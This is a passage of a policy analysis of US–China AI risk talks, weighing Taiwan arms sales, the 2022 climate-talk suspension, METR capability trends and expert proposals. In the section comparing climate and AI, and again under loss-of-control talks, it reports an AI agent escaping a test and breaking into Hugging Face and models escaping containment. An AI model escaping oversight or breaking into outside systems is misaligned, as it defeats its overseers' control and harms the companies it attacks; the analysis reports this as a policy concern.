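It is unclear whether officials held the November round separately from the Shenzhen summit. The Korea Times interpreted the White House's reference to the next exchange as meaning the summit itself. If the November round consisted only of the presidents' conversation, the AI channel has had one working-level meeting since 2024, and that meeting was part of a trade negotiation.

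### Arms for Taiwan over the same months

The Trump administration had put together another arms package for Taiwan by February 2026. It was worth about $14 billion and included interceptor missiles for the Patriot air defence system. According to the Financial Times, officials planned to notify Congress that month but delayed after criticism from Beijing.

After the May summit, Trump told Fox News that he was holding the weapons "in abeyance" and called them "a very good negotiating chip". He also said he had discussed arms sales with Xi, which alarmed people in Taipei because Washington had assured Taiwan in 1982 that it had not agreed to consult Beijing on such sales. Taiwan's government said Washington had not told it of a delay, according to Blanchard and Lee (2026), in *Taiwan says it has not been told by US of arms sales*.

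On 4 August, Focus Taiwan's *Trump to send US$14 billion Taiwan arms package to Congress* (2026) reported that Michael McCaul, a senior Republican in Congress, expected Trump to submit the package soon and said that relations with Beijing would not affect arms sales. Five weeks later, the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank in Washington, wrote that a White House review was still delaying it. On 29 September, after Xi's visit, Taiwan's defence minister insisted that American arms sales were unchanged, but ABC News' *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026) reported that the package remained on hold. It was still stalled in mid-November, nine months after the planned notification.

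Other military support continued. The $11.1 billion package was going ahead, and Taiwan received its first two F-16V fighter jets in October 2026 and three more in early November, according to ABC News' *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* (2026). The jets are part of a backlog of American orders worth almost $30 billion. During the summer, the American Institute in Taiwan published a photograph of a joint patrol by the two coast guards, a kind of cooperation Washington rarely acknowledges. China increased its military and other pressure on the island, so people there had less of the calm that existed between Washington and Beijing in 2026.

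### Three explanations for the calm

The most optimistic explanation is that the dispute over Taiwan does not affect the AI talks. Xi raised the island in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, but still agreed to work on AI at the first two meetings. Deliveries of fighter jets in October and November did not stop him from discussing AI with Trump. To punish Washington for arms sales, Beijing targeted Colby's visit, which concerned defence, and not the AI talks. Similarly, in 2024 it stopped arms control talks but kept the climate channel open.

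China has never promised to continue the AI talks during a dispute over Taiwan, and Xi's warning in May that mishandling Taiwan would endanger "the entire relationship" applies to those talks too. The Colby case suggests that Beijing still makes contact depend on American conduct over Taiwan, but selectively. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told the Financial Times that Colby might have used the trip to discuss military AI, so the arms dispute may already have prevented one conversation between the two countries about AI risk.

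A less comfortable explanation is that Washington is holding back on Taiwan to keep good relations with Beijing. The evidence for this is fairly direct. Officials delayed the $14 billion package after Beijing complained, and President Trump publicly called it a bargaining chip. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA specialist on China, told the Financial Times that Beijing knew Trump would not end arms sales but wanted no major announcement until after Xi's September visit. Trump made none. Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026) reports that analysts then predicted he might wait longer because he and Xi were due to meet twice more in 2026.

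The wording of the White House fact sheets may be another trace of this. In May, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) described a relationship "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". By September the wording was "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". When Chinese officials use the word "respect", they include respect for their position on Taiwan. But one added word is weak evidence, and it may have been only a courtesy to a guest. David Perdue, the American ambassador to China, said that Trump had not changed Taiwan policy, as The Jerusalem Post reported in *Arming Taiwan an important US interest*.

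The effect of the restraint is much less certain. The reports connect the delayed package to the summits and to Colby's visit, but none shows that China demanded the delay in exchange for AI talks. Trump also wanted Chinese purchases of American farm goods and coal, more rare earths and help with Iran. It seems more likely that restraint helps the relationship as a whole, including the AI talks.

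Some experts in Taiwan blame limited arms production rather than political restraint. Kuo Yu-jen, a defence specialist who directs Taiwan's Institute for National Policy Research, told the Associated Press that American forces were using some of the same missiles in the war with Iran and that supplies were low. "I don't think this is a political issue", he said. Some of Taiwan's orders were already late when Trump returned to office.

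Kuo's explanation accounts well for late deliveries but less well for the stalled $14 billion package, because a president can notify Congress of a proposed sale before the weapons are available, and deliveries usually follow years later. Production limits may have made the delay easier for Trump, since Taiwan would not have received the weapons soon in any case. But they do not explain why his officials planned to notify Congress in February and then stopped, or why he described the package as something to negotiate with.

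Taiwan may also matter less to this White House than it did to Biden's. Arthur Zhin-Sheng Wang of Taiwan's Central Police University told the Associated Press that the island "isn't a core issue" for Trump's administration in its dealings with Beijing. Trump has been publicly ambivalent about the island and wants it to spend more on its own defence. If he has little interest in gestures of support, Beijing has fewer reasons to be angry, whether or not the two countries are holding talks on AI.

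The record arms sale of December 2025 is hard to reconcile with the view that Trump is indifferent to Taiwan. American officials also say he has approved more weapons for the island than any other president, and an indifferent president could have avoided much trouble by selling it less. The sale also counts against the restraint explanation, since Trump approved it only seven weeks after meeting Xi in Busan. The simplest explanation that fits these facts is that he began to hold back after seeing Beijing's reaction, with a summit approaching, and found this easy because Taiwan was not among his priorities. If so, restraint and indifference both played a part, and there has been little need to insulate the AI talks from the dispute over Taiwan.

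### No test like August 2022

Nothing comparable to Pelosi's visit has happened since the AI talks resumed. The period's largest confrontation, the December 2025 exercise, ended more than four months before Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI, so Beijing had no AI talks to suspend at the time.

A possible shock came in May, when Trump said he would speak to President Lai. No sitting American president has spoken to a Taiwanese leader since 1979. Officials had not scheduled a call at that point, and none appears to have taken place since.

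While the arms package is on hold, the continuation of the AI talks is little evidence of whether they are insulated from the Taiwan dispute or depend on American restraint. Suppose the two explanations seem equally likely at the start, and the talks have a 90 percent chance of continuing under either one while the package is on hold. If the talks do continue, the odds stay even, because this was equally likely under both explanations. Now suppose Trump sends the package to Congress. The talks might have an 80 percent chance of surviving if they are insulated, but only 20 percent if they depend on restraint. Their survival would then move the odds from even to four to one in favour of insulation. The percentages are invented, but they show why the outcome of the talks in a single tense month would be better evidence than their continuation through a quiet year.

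The AI channel is also young. By 5 December 2026, only 76 days had passed since the New York meeting. The climate channel ran for more than fifteen months after the Shanghai statement, despite several warnings from Chinese leaders, before Beijing suspended it.

The dispute over Taiwan could soon test the AI talks. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. After that, the reason analysts gave in September for Trump to wait will no longer apply. The trade truce expires on 10 January. Republicans lost the midterm elections in November, so the House will probably choose a new Speaker in January. Lawmakers from both parties have urged Trump to continue arms sales to Taiwan, and the next Speaker, like Pelosi in 2022, will not need his permission to visit Taiwan.

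## What the climate record does and does not suggest for AI risk talks

If Beijing suspends the AI talks over Taiwan, officials on both sides will compare the decision with its suspension of climate talks in August 2022 over Pelosi's visit. In arguments about AI, American diplomats already cite that suspension as an example of China manipulating dialogue for political gain, according to *MAD problem*. Chinese writers prefer a friendlier comparison, and just before the May 2026 summit the official People's Daily listed AI safety risks alongside climate change as a challenge for both countries, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

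### What climate and AI have in common

Climate change and AI can both cause harm across borders. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent (a model that acts by itself on computers) had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Engineers reportedly contained it with help from an open model made by the Chinese company Z.ai, as Xiao recounts. But greenhouse gases do their damage over decades, and a lost year of climate cooperation makes it slightly worse, while one AI accident could do great damage in a day.

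The United States and China produce about 45 percent of the world's emissions, but their companies build nearly all of the most capable AI models. A bilateral agreement on AI could therefore cover more of the problem than any climate agreement between them.

The balance between the two countries is different in AI, though. China emits far more than the United States but has roughly one-seventh of America's computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). The newspaper reported that China has long resisted bilateral negotiations in fields where it believes it is behind. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who works on AI safety, sees a closer parallel in nuclear weapons, where China appears to be racing for parity before it will negotiate limits.

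Climate and AI officials both depend on their leaders for permission. Kerry and Xie needed the Bali summit to resume formal talks, and the two governments have taken each main step on AI at or after a meeting between their presidents. This dependence may harm the AI talks more than the climate talks. Seth Center, who helped lead the American team in Geneva, told Hindustan Times that China's "scripted" diplomacy doesn't suit a subject as new and fluid as AI. Scripted diplomacy is less of a handicap in talks about emission targets, which governments revise every five years.

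Both governments have also used talks on climate and AI to show that relations are improving. Kimmel warns that each government may want to "talk but do nothing" on AI, because the talks fill out a thin list of summit results and make it look responsible. Governments can easily open such a channel after a good summit, and they lose little by closing it in a quarrel.

### Where the comparison breaks down

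The most important difference is that the US and China are competing in AI for military and commercial advantage. Climate policy also involved commercial interests, but these mostly encouraged China to cut emissions, because Chinese companies made money from solar panels and batteries. In AI, the profits and military benefits go to whoever moves fastest.

The payoff table in the first section can show what this does to cooperation. Suppose that a country that restrains itself alone also loses *r* units of advantage to its rival. Cheating on a cooperative partner then brings 2 + *r* units once, instead of 2, while continued restraint is still worth 1/(1 − δ). Cooperation holds only when

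1/(1 − δ) ≥ 2 + *r*

With no rivalry (*r* = 0), δ must be at least 0.5, as before. It must be at least 0.75 if *r* is 2, and at least 0.9 if *r* is 8. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that rivals need much more patience to cooperate when a temporary lead is valuable.

If a lead might be permanent, patience doesn't help, because there are no later rounds in which to punish cheating. Trump seems to see AI roughly this way. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a global slowdown of AI development. Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

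Taiwan is part of the AI contest, as it never was of climate policy. Taiwanese factories, above all TSMC's, make most of the world's advanced AI chips, including those that American export controls cover. In Haas's terms, climate had only a tactical link to Taiwan, while AI has a substantive one. Kerry could tell Wang Yi that Taiwan had nothing to do with methane, but an American official who wants to discuss how much computing power each country has will soon have to discuss Taiwanese chips.

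AI policy could also raise the risk of conflict over Taiwan. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* suggests that if Washington pursued AI mainly for military supremacy or to stir up dissent in China, Chinese leaders might see American AI as a threat to their rule and speed up plans to invade Taiwan or target the chip supply. This is speculation about an extreme case, but a dispute over methane could not have made war over Taiwan more likely.

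Private companies hold much of the knowledge that AI negotiators need. Xiao uses the term "expertise-authority gap" for the split between companies, universities and safety researchers, who understand the most advanced models, and governments, which make policy and handle crises. Officials could learn about coal plants and methane leaks from their own agencies, but they can't learn what an unreleased model can do unless its developer shows them. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that Anthropic decided by itself to refuse a Chinese think tank access to Mythos, a model that is very good at finding security flaws.

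Companies also have their own reasons to hurry. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, observes that Silicon Valley leaders often say China leaves them no choice but to race, although they seem to face the most pressure from one another. If that is right, an understanding with Beijing would remove only part of the pressure.

Finally, AI has no equivalent of the annual UN climate conference. During the 2022 freeze, Kerry and Xie could meet at that year's conference, COP27, without either government having to invite the other. There have been international AI summits, and in 2023 both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, 2025). But no treaty brings AI envoys together every year to negotiate a text.

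Newer AI institutions may keep the United States and China apart. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which government testing bodies from several countries launched in 2024, left China out. In July 2026 China and 28 other countries formed the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which many in Washington regard as a rival to American initiatives. The nearest substitute for a conference is unofficial "Track II" meetings. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety, counts 12 series of these meetings between China and the West, according to Kimmel. The meetings would let experts keep talking during a freeze, but Hindustan Times reported that American officials distrust them and allege that China sends spies.

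### How much AI changes during a freeze

AI also changes much faster than the climate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks their progress by estimating each model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports that the time horizon on largely software tasks now doubles about every 110 days.

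If progress continues at this rate, the time horizon grows during a freeze of *d* days by a factor of

2^(*d*/110)

The table applies this to the interruption in the climate talks. The last column uses a slower doubling time of seven months, which METR (2026) gave for 2019 to 2025.

| Point reached in the climate talks | Days after suspension | Doublings at 3.6 months | Growth in task length | Growth at 7 months |
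|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to resume, in Bali | 101 | 0.9 | 1.9 times | 1.4 times |
| First full negotiation, in Beijing | 346 | 3.2 | 8.9 times | 3.1 times |
| Sunnylands Statement | 466 | 4.3 | 19 times | 4.6 times |

If Beijing suspended AI talks when the best models could do two-hour tasks, the models would be able to do tasks of nearly four hours after 101 days and about 38 hours, close to a full working week, after 466 days. The planet warms by only a few hundredths of a degree in 466 days.

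When Kerry and Xie revived their working group in 2023, they could keep most of its 2021 programme because methane was still leaking from the same mines and landfills. After a similar break, AI officials might find that their list of dangerous capabilities, or their definition of which models need testing, was out of date. They would do better to agree on procedures that can outlast a break, such as whom to call after an incident and how often to revise the list.

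A freeze does less harm than these figures suggest if the talks were achieving little. The AI delegations went 859 days between meetings in Geneva and New York, and models improved greatly in that time. But officials in Geneva had spent much of their one meeting on export controls, so another meeting in 2025 might not have made anyone safer.

Task length is also only a rough measure of danger. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that it expects time horizons to differ enormously between fields. A model that can do a programming task that would take a person a week may be much less able to help someone make a pathogen.

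The tasks are also tidier than real work, with clear instructions and answers a computer can check. Models do worse when success is a matter of judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The danger of a 50 percent success rate depends on the attack. A hacker who can try five times at those odds has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once, but a plot that needs five such steps to work in a row has only a 3 percent chance. Both figures assume that the attempts are independent, which is often untrue of AI models. Danger also depends on who can use a model, how good its safeguards are and how quickly defenders repair weaknesses. The danger may hardly change for a year, then jump once a model can do the one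 step that attackers could not do themselves.

The doubling time is uncertain. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. It also found that the trend depends somewhat on the mix of tasks. Even at the slower rate, the capabilities under discussion would more than quadruple during an interruption as long as the one in the climate talks.

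### Kimmel's survey

Before the September 2026 summit, Kimmel asked thirteen experts which AI subjects were worth raising with Beijing, and published the results in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on AI safety or took part in Track II meetings about it. Kimmel gave them twelve topics, some taken from Siddiqui and colleagues.

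The experts rated each topic from 1 to 5 on two scales. *Feasibility* was the chance that government talks could make meaningful progress on the topic, given the many ways US–China talks fail. *Value* was the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

The former officials and the Track II and safety experts broadly agreed that cooperation on these topics would be valuable, but the experts were more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent. The former officials rated only two topics above 50 percent for feasibility. One was nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already agreed on a sentence in Lima. The other was using new AI models to find and repair weaknesses in open-source software. Kimmel thought a statement of principles might help with the software work, but that the work itself would need close cooperation.

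Four topics did best on feasibility and value combined:

- Help that current or near-future models could give to people seeking chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- Biosecurity controls on models
- Risks specific to non-state actors
- Renewed talks on nuclear risk

Kimmel explains that experts can discuss the first three threats technically and that the two governments' interests generally align on them. Yet the former officials rated none of the three above 50 percent for feasibility. These topics lead the combined ranking because the experts thought them important, and probably because the Track II group was more hopeful, so their high rank is not good evidence that talks on them will succeed.

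Thirteen people are too few for firm conclusions. If one of the seven officials had changed a rating from 2 to 4, the group's average would have risen by almost 0.3 points, which could reorder topics with similar scores. Kimmel found the participants through professional contacts, with some referrals for the Track II group. People who spend their time in Track II meetings probably believe in dialogue more than most, while former negotiators may remember their failures best. A rating on a five-point scale is not a measured probability, so "50 percent" suggests more precision than the survey had. The officials were all American, so nobody in the survey could speak for the Chinese government about what it would accept.

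Even so, the split between the groups fits the climate record. The technical case for the climate working group was good in both 2021 and 2022, but Beijing suspended the talks for an unrelated reason. Former officials have seen this happen more than once. Kimmel lists earlier pullbacks after NATO bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001. An expert who asks only whether a topic suits both countries will miss the risk of such suspensions.

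### A narrow technical exchange

MacCarthy and Schonander want the AI talks to be a regular exchange between government specialists, without bargaining. Each side would explain how it tests models and reduces a few specific risks: cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, and errors that could cripple critical infrastructure. Neither would make its precautions depend on the other's. The talks would leave out export controls, Chinese access to American models, and any pressure on China to stop releasing open models. Red lines might come later, once the two sides had built some trust.

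This plan's advantage is that neither government has to believe the other's promises, because each would want these precautions anyway, as with the Lima statement. Hawks could accept it too. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who wants tighter export controls, supports AI safety talks that leave those controls out, although he hopes for agreed limits on what each country develops.

The methane work between Kerry and Xie was similar. Better measurement helped each country whatever the other did, and China eventually published a methane plan. On coal, where Washington wanted something costly, years of talks achieved almost nothing. A technical exchange on AI could likewise spread good ways of testing models, but it probably would not make either country slow work on a model that its army or companies wanted.

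Sharing methods is also riskier in AI than it was with climate. Teaching Chinese officials to find methane leaks did not help them to cause leaks. The Carnegie Endowment points out that working out how to test an AI model for a dangerous ability can be close to working out how to build that ability. Singer therefore proposes that both sides withhold the prompts they use to extract sensitive data from models, along with any specialised biological knowledge that could increase the danger.

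Keeping chips out of the talks depends on Beijing as well as Washington. China has often asked for looser export controls as a condition for discussing AI. An adviser to the Chinese government told Hindustan Times that Beijing may no longer feel it has to ask, because Chinese companies have released a series of impressive models since April 2026. If the adviser is right, the narrow plan has a better chance than it had in Geneva. But the two governments have since put AI into trade talks, where chips are hard to avoid.

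### Early talks on loss of control

Other experts think there is no time to waste on a modest exchange. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the liberal Center for American Progress, urged Washington to use the first opportunity to discuss with Beijing the risk of humans losing control of AI, along with ways to slow development if necessary. It pointed to the models that had escaped containment and to signs that AI was beginning to automate building its successors. It also cited an open letter from more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, who wanted the US government to support international efforts to "pace" this automation.

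The think tank proposed five results for the September talks:

1. An emergency line for AI safety
2. A shared definition of a "genuine security threat", a phrase from a post by China's state broadcaster
3. A working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting
4. A commitment by both countries to publish research on controlling AI
5. A joint statement by the two presidents

Of these, the governments agreed in September only to the emergency line, in the form of the incident channel.

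The argument rests on self-interest. The Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and an AI system that spread chaos across China would threaten its rule. Chinese leaders may think such a system is most likely to come from an American company rushing to beat its competitors, which would give them a reason to ask what Washington is doing about it. There is some evidence that they worry about AI safety. Xue Lan, who heads a state committee of AI experts, has said that models should not improve themselves continuously without human involvement. But Ryan Fedasiuk, another former Biden official, suggests in *MAD problem* that China's stated concerns are a performance to make Americans look bad.

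The climate record is particularly discouraging for agreement on the pace of AI development. While Kerry was in Beijing in July 2023, Xi said that China alone must decide the path, pace and intensity of its emission cuts. He is unlikely to be more flexible about a technology on which he thinks China's economic and military future depends. Chinese state media called Amodei's slowdown proposal a ploy to hold China back. Washington has been no keener to slow down. Treasury Secretary Bessent ruled out a pause two weeks before the September summit because "the Chinese won't pause".

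Early talks can still be useful, even when agreement would require difficult concessions. Kerry needed more than two years from his first visit as envoy to get China's promise at Sunnylands to cover all greenhouse gases in its 2035 target. If talks on AI risk take as long, officials have a good reason to start them before they expect to agree.

The publishing proposal may be the easiest to carry out. The Center for American Progress argues that American companies might benefit from sharing their research on AI control even if Chinese companies did not reciprocate, since safer Chinese models would also protect Americans. If Washington kept this commitment for its own benefit, a dispute over Taiwan would not have to interrupt it.

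### Cooperation without trust

Xiao, deputy director of a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, doesn't think the two countries need to trust each other before they cooperate. She divides the agenda into three parts. She sees the clearest opening for cooperation in countering misuse by terrorists and criminals, where the two sides could draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyberattacks. On failures of advanced systems, a joint group could compare how each country tests systems and reports incidents. She expects social effects, such as harm to children and lost jobs, to be the least politically difficult part.

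Xiao is especially concerned that one country could mistake an AI accident for an attack. If an American system malfunctioned and damaged a Chinese power grid, for example, Chinese leaders might have only hours to decide whether Washington had done it deliberately. She proposes that agencies in both countries name emergency contact points, which could later grow into a fuller crisis system. These contacts would be useful even to governments that deeply distrust each other.

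Kerry and Xie reached all three of their joint statements while relations were poor, which supports her view that trust need not come first. The talks also continued after Tsai met McCarthy in 2023. But a contact point is useful only if the other side answers, and the Chinese defence minister did not take the American call after the balloon incident.

Part of Xiao's argument resembles what Chinese officials told Kerry in 2021. She writes that progress needs "a minimum level of mutual confidence" and a helpful political environment. She asks both sides to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. Her request is much milder than Wang Yi's warning about the oasis and the desert, and she criticises Beijing for not setting out a clear agenda. But a government that wanted to stop the talks could use the same reasoning, and Washington adopts technology restrictions often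 enough that Beijing could nearly always point to a recent one.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact based on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes rather than goodwill, because restraint makes sense only if each country is confident that the other is also constrained. The climate talks never had to meet this standard in full. Neither country faced a penalty for missing its targets. Outsiders could get a fair idea of China's progress from its power plants and fuel use, whereas an advanced model in training is much harder to observe from abroad.

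### Agencies with expertise and authority

Even if both governments want talks on AI risk, they may lack people who can conduct them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (June 2026) argues that neither country has an agency that combines technical skill, authority over national security and access to top leaders. It says presidential approval "produces a channel, not a process" without such an agency.

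In Washington, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation knows the most about testing advanced models, but it relies on voluntary arrangements with companies and cannot stop a release. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the center's new head four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic. The Treasury leads the talks with China but has few staff to spare for AI. The Energy Department has skills the other agencies lack. Its experts have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in secret since 2024.

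China divides work on AI risk among regulators, ministries, the security services and the army. Its nearest counterpart to the American testing centre is CnAISDA, a network of research institutions. The network doesn't test models itself, although several of its members do. An American official who wanted to compare test results would struggle to find one Chinese official with both the knowledge and the authority to respond.

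The Asia Society doesn't want to delay talks until new agencies are ready, and hopes that the talks will push both governments to build them. It expects the process to take at least one to two years. If METR's recent trend continued, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about tenfold in one year and a hundredfold in two, so what agencies learned early on might be out of date before they had finished learning the job.

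The record supports part of this view. Kerry and Xie were ready to use the opening in Bali, whereas nobody had the job of following up the Lima statement. The Asia Society argues, less convincingly, that the Geneva talks lapsed after the change of American government mainly because generalist diplomats had staffed them. But the climate talks had specialists, a working group and a dedicated State Department office, and the same change of government ended them too. Expert agencies can help governments use an opening for talks, but they cannot make an unwilling president pursue it.

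### The sceptics

Sceptics expect AI talks to benefit Beijing more than Washington. Kimmel, who disagrees with them, sets out their case fairly. Long negotiations delay changes to the status quo, which suits China in some fields. The two governments may also agree on words that they understand differently. When Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may mean protecting China's technology from foreigners as much as protecting users from harm.

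They also cite broken promises, such as the 2015 agreement between Xi and Obama that neither government would knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. Kimmel calls that agreement short-lived and unenforceable, partly because neither side trusted the other to judge "intent". An AI agreement that banned development with harmful intent would have the same weakness.

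The climate record supports the sceptics on one important point. Beijing warned that it might use the climate talks as leverage, and then did. AI negotiators should be prepared for the possibility that it will do the same with their talks.

The record gives less support to the idea that Beijing gains from such tactics. Washington made no visible concession on Taiwan to reopen the climate talks, and Beijing resumed them within months. China also kept its promise on greenhouse gases after Trump closed the channel. A Chinese sceptic could make a similar list of American failures, starting with the two exits from the Paris Agreement.

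Leverage may work better for Beijing in 2026 than it did in 2022, since Trump has called a delayed arms package for Taiwan a bargaining chip. If Chinese leaders concluded that threatening to damage relations brings results on Taiwan, they would have more reason to threaten the AI talks too.

Some former American officials answer the sceptics by arguing that talks are worthwhile even if they produce no agreement. Jeannette Chu, who spent years as a US diplomat in China, argued that they are useful because they show Washington where Chinese AI is going, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). This is a good reason for Washington to attend, and it does not depend on Chinese promises. Chu also said that talks help the United States understand China's vulnerabilities and "how to exploit" them, which gives Chinese officials a reason to stick to prepared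 remarks.
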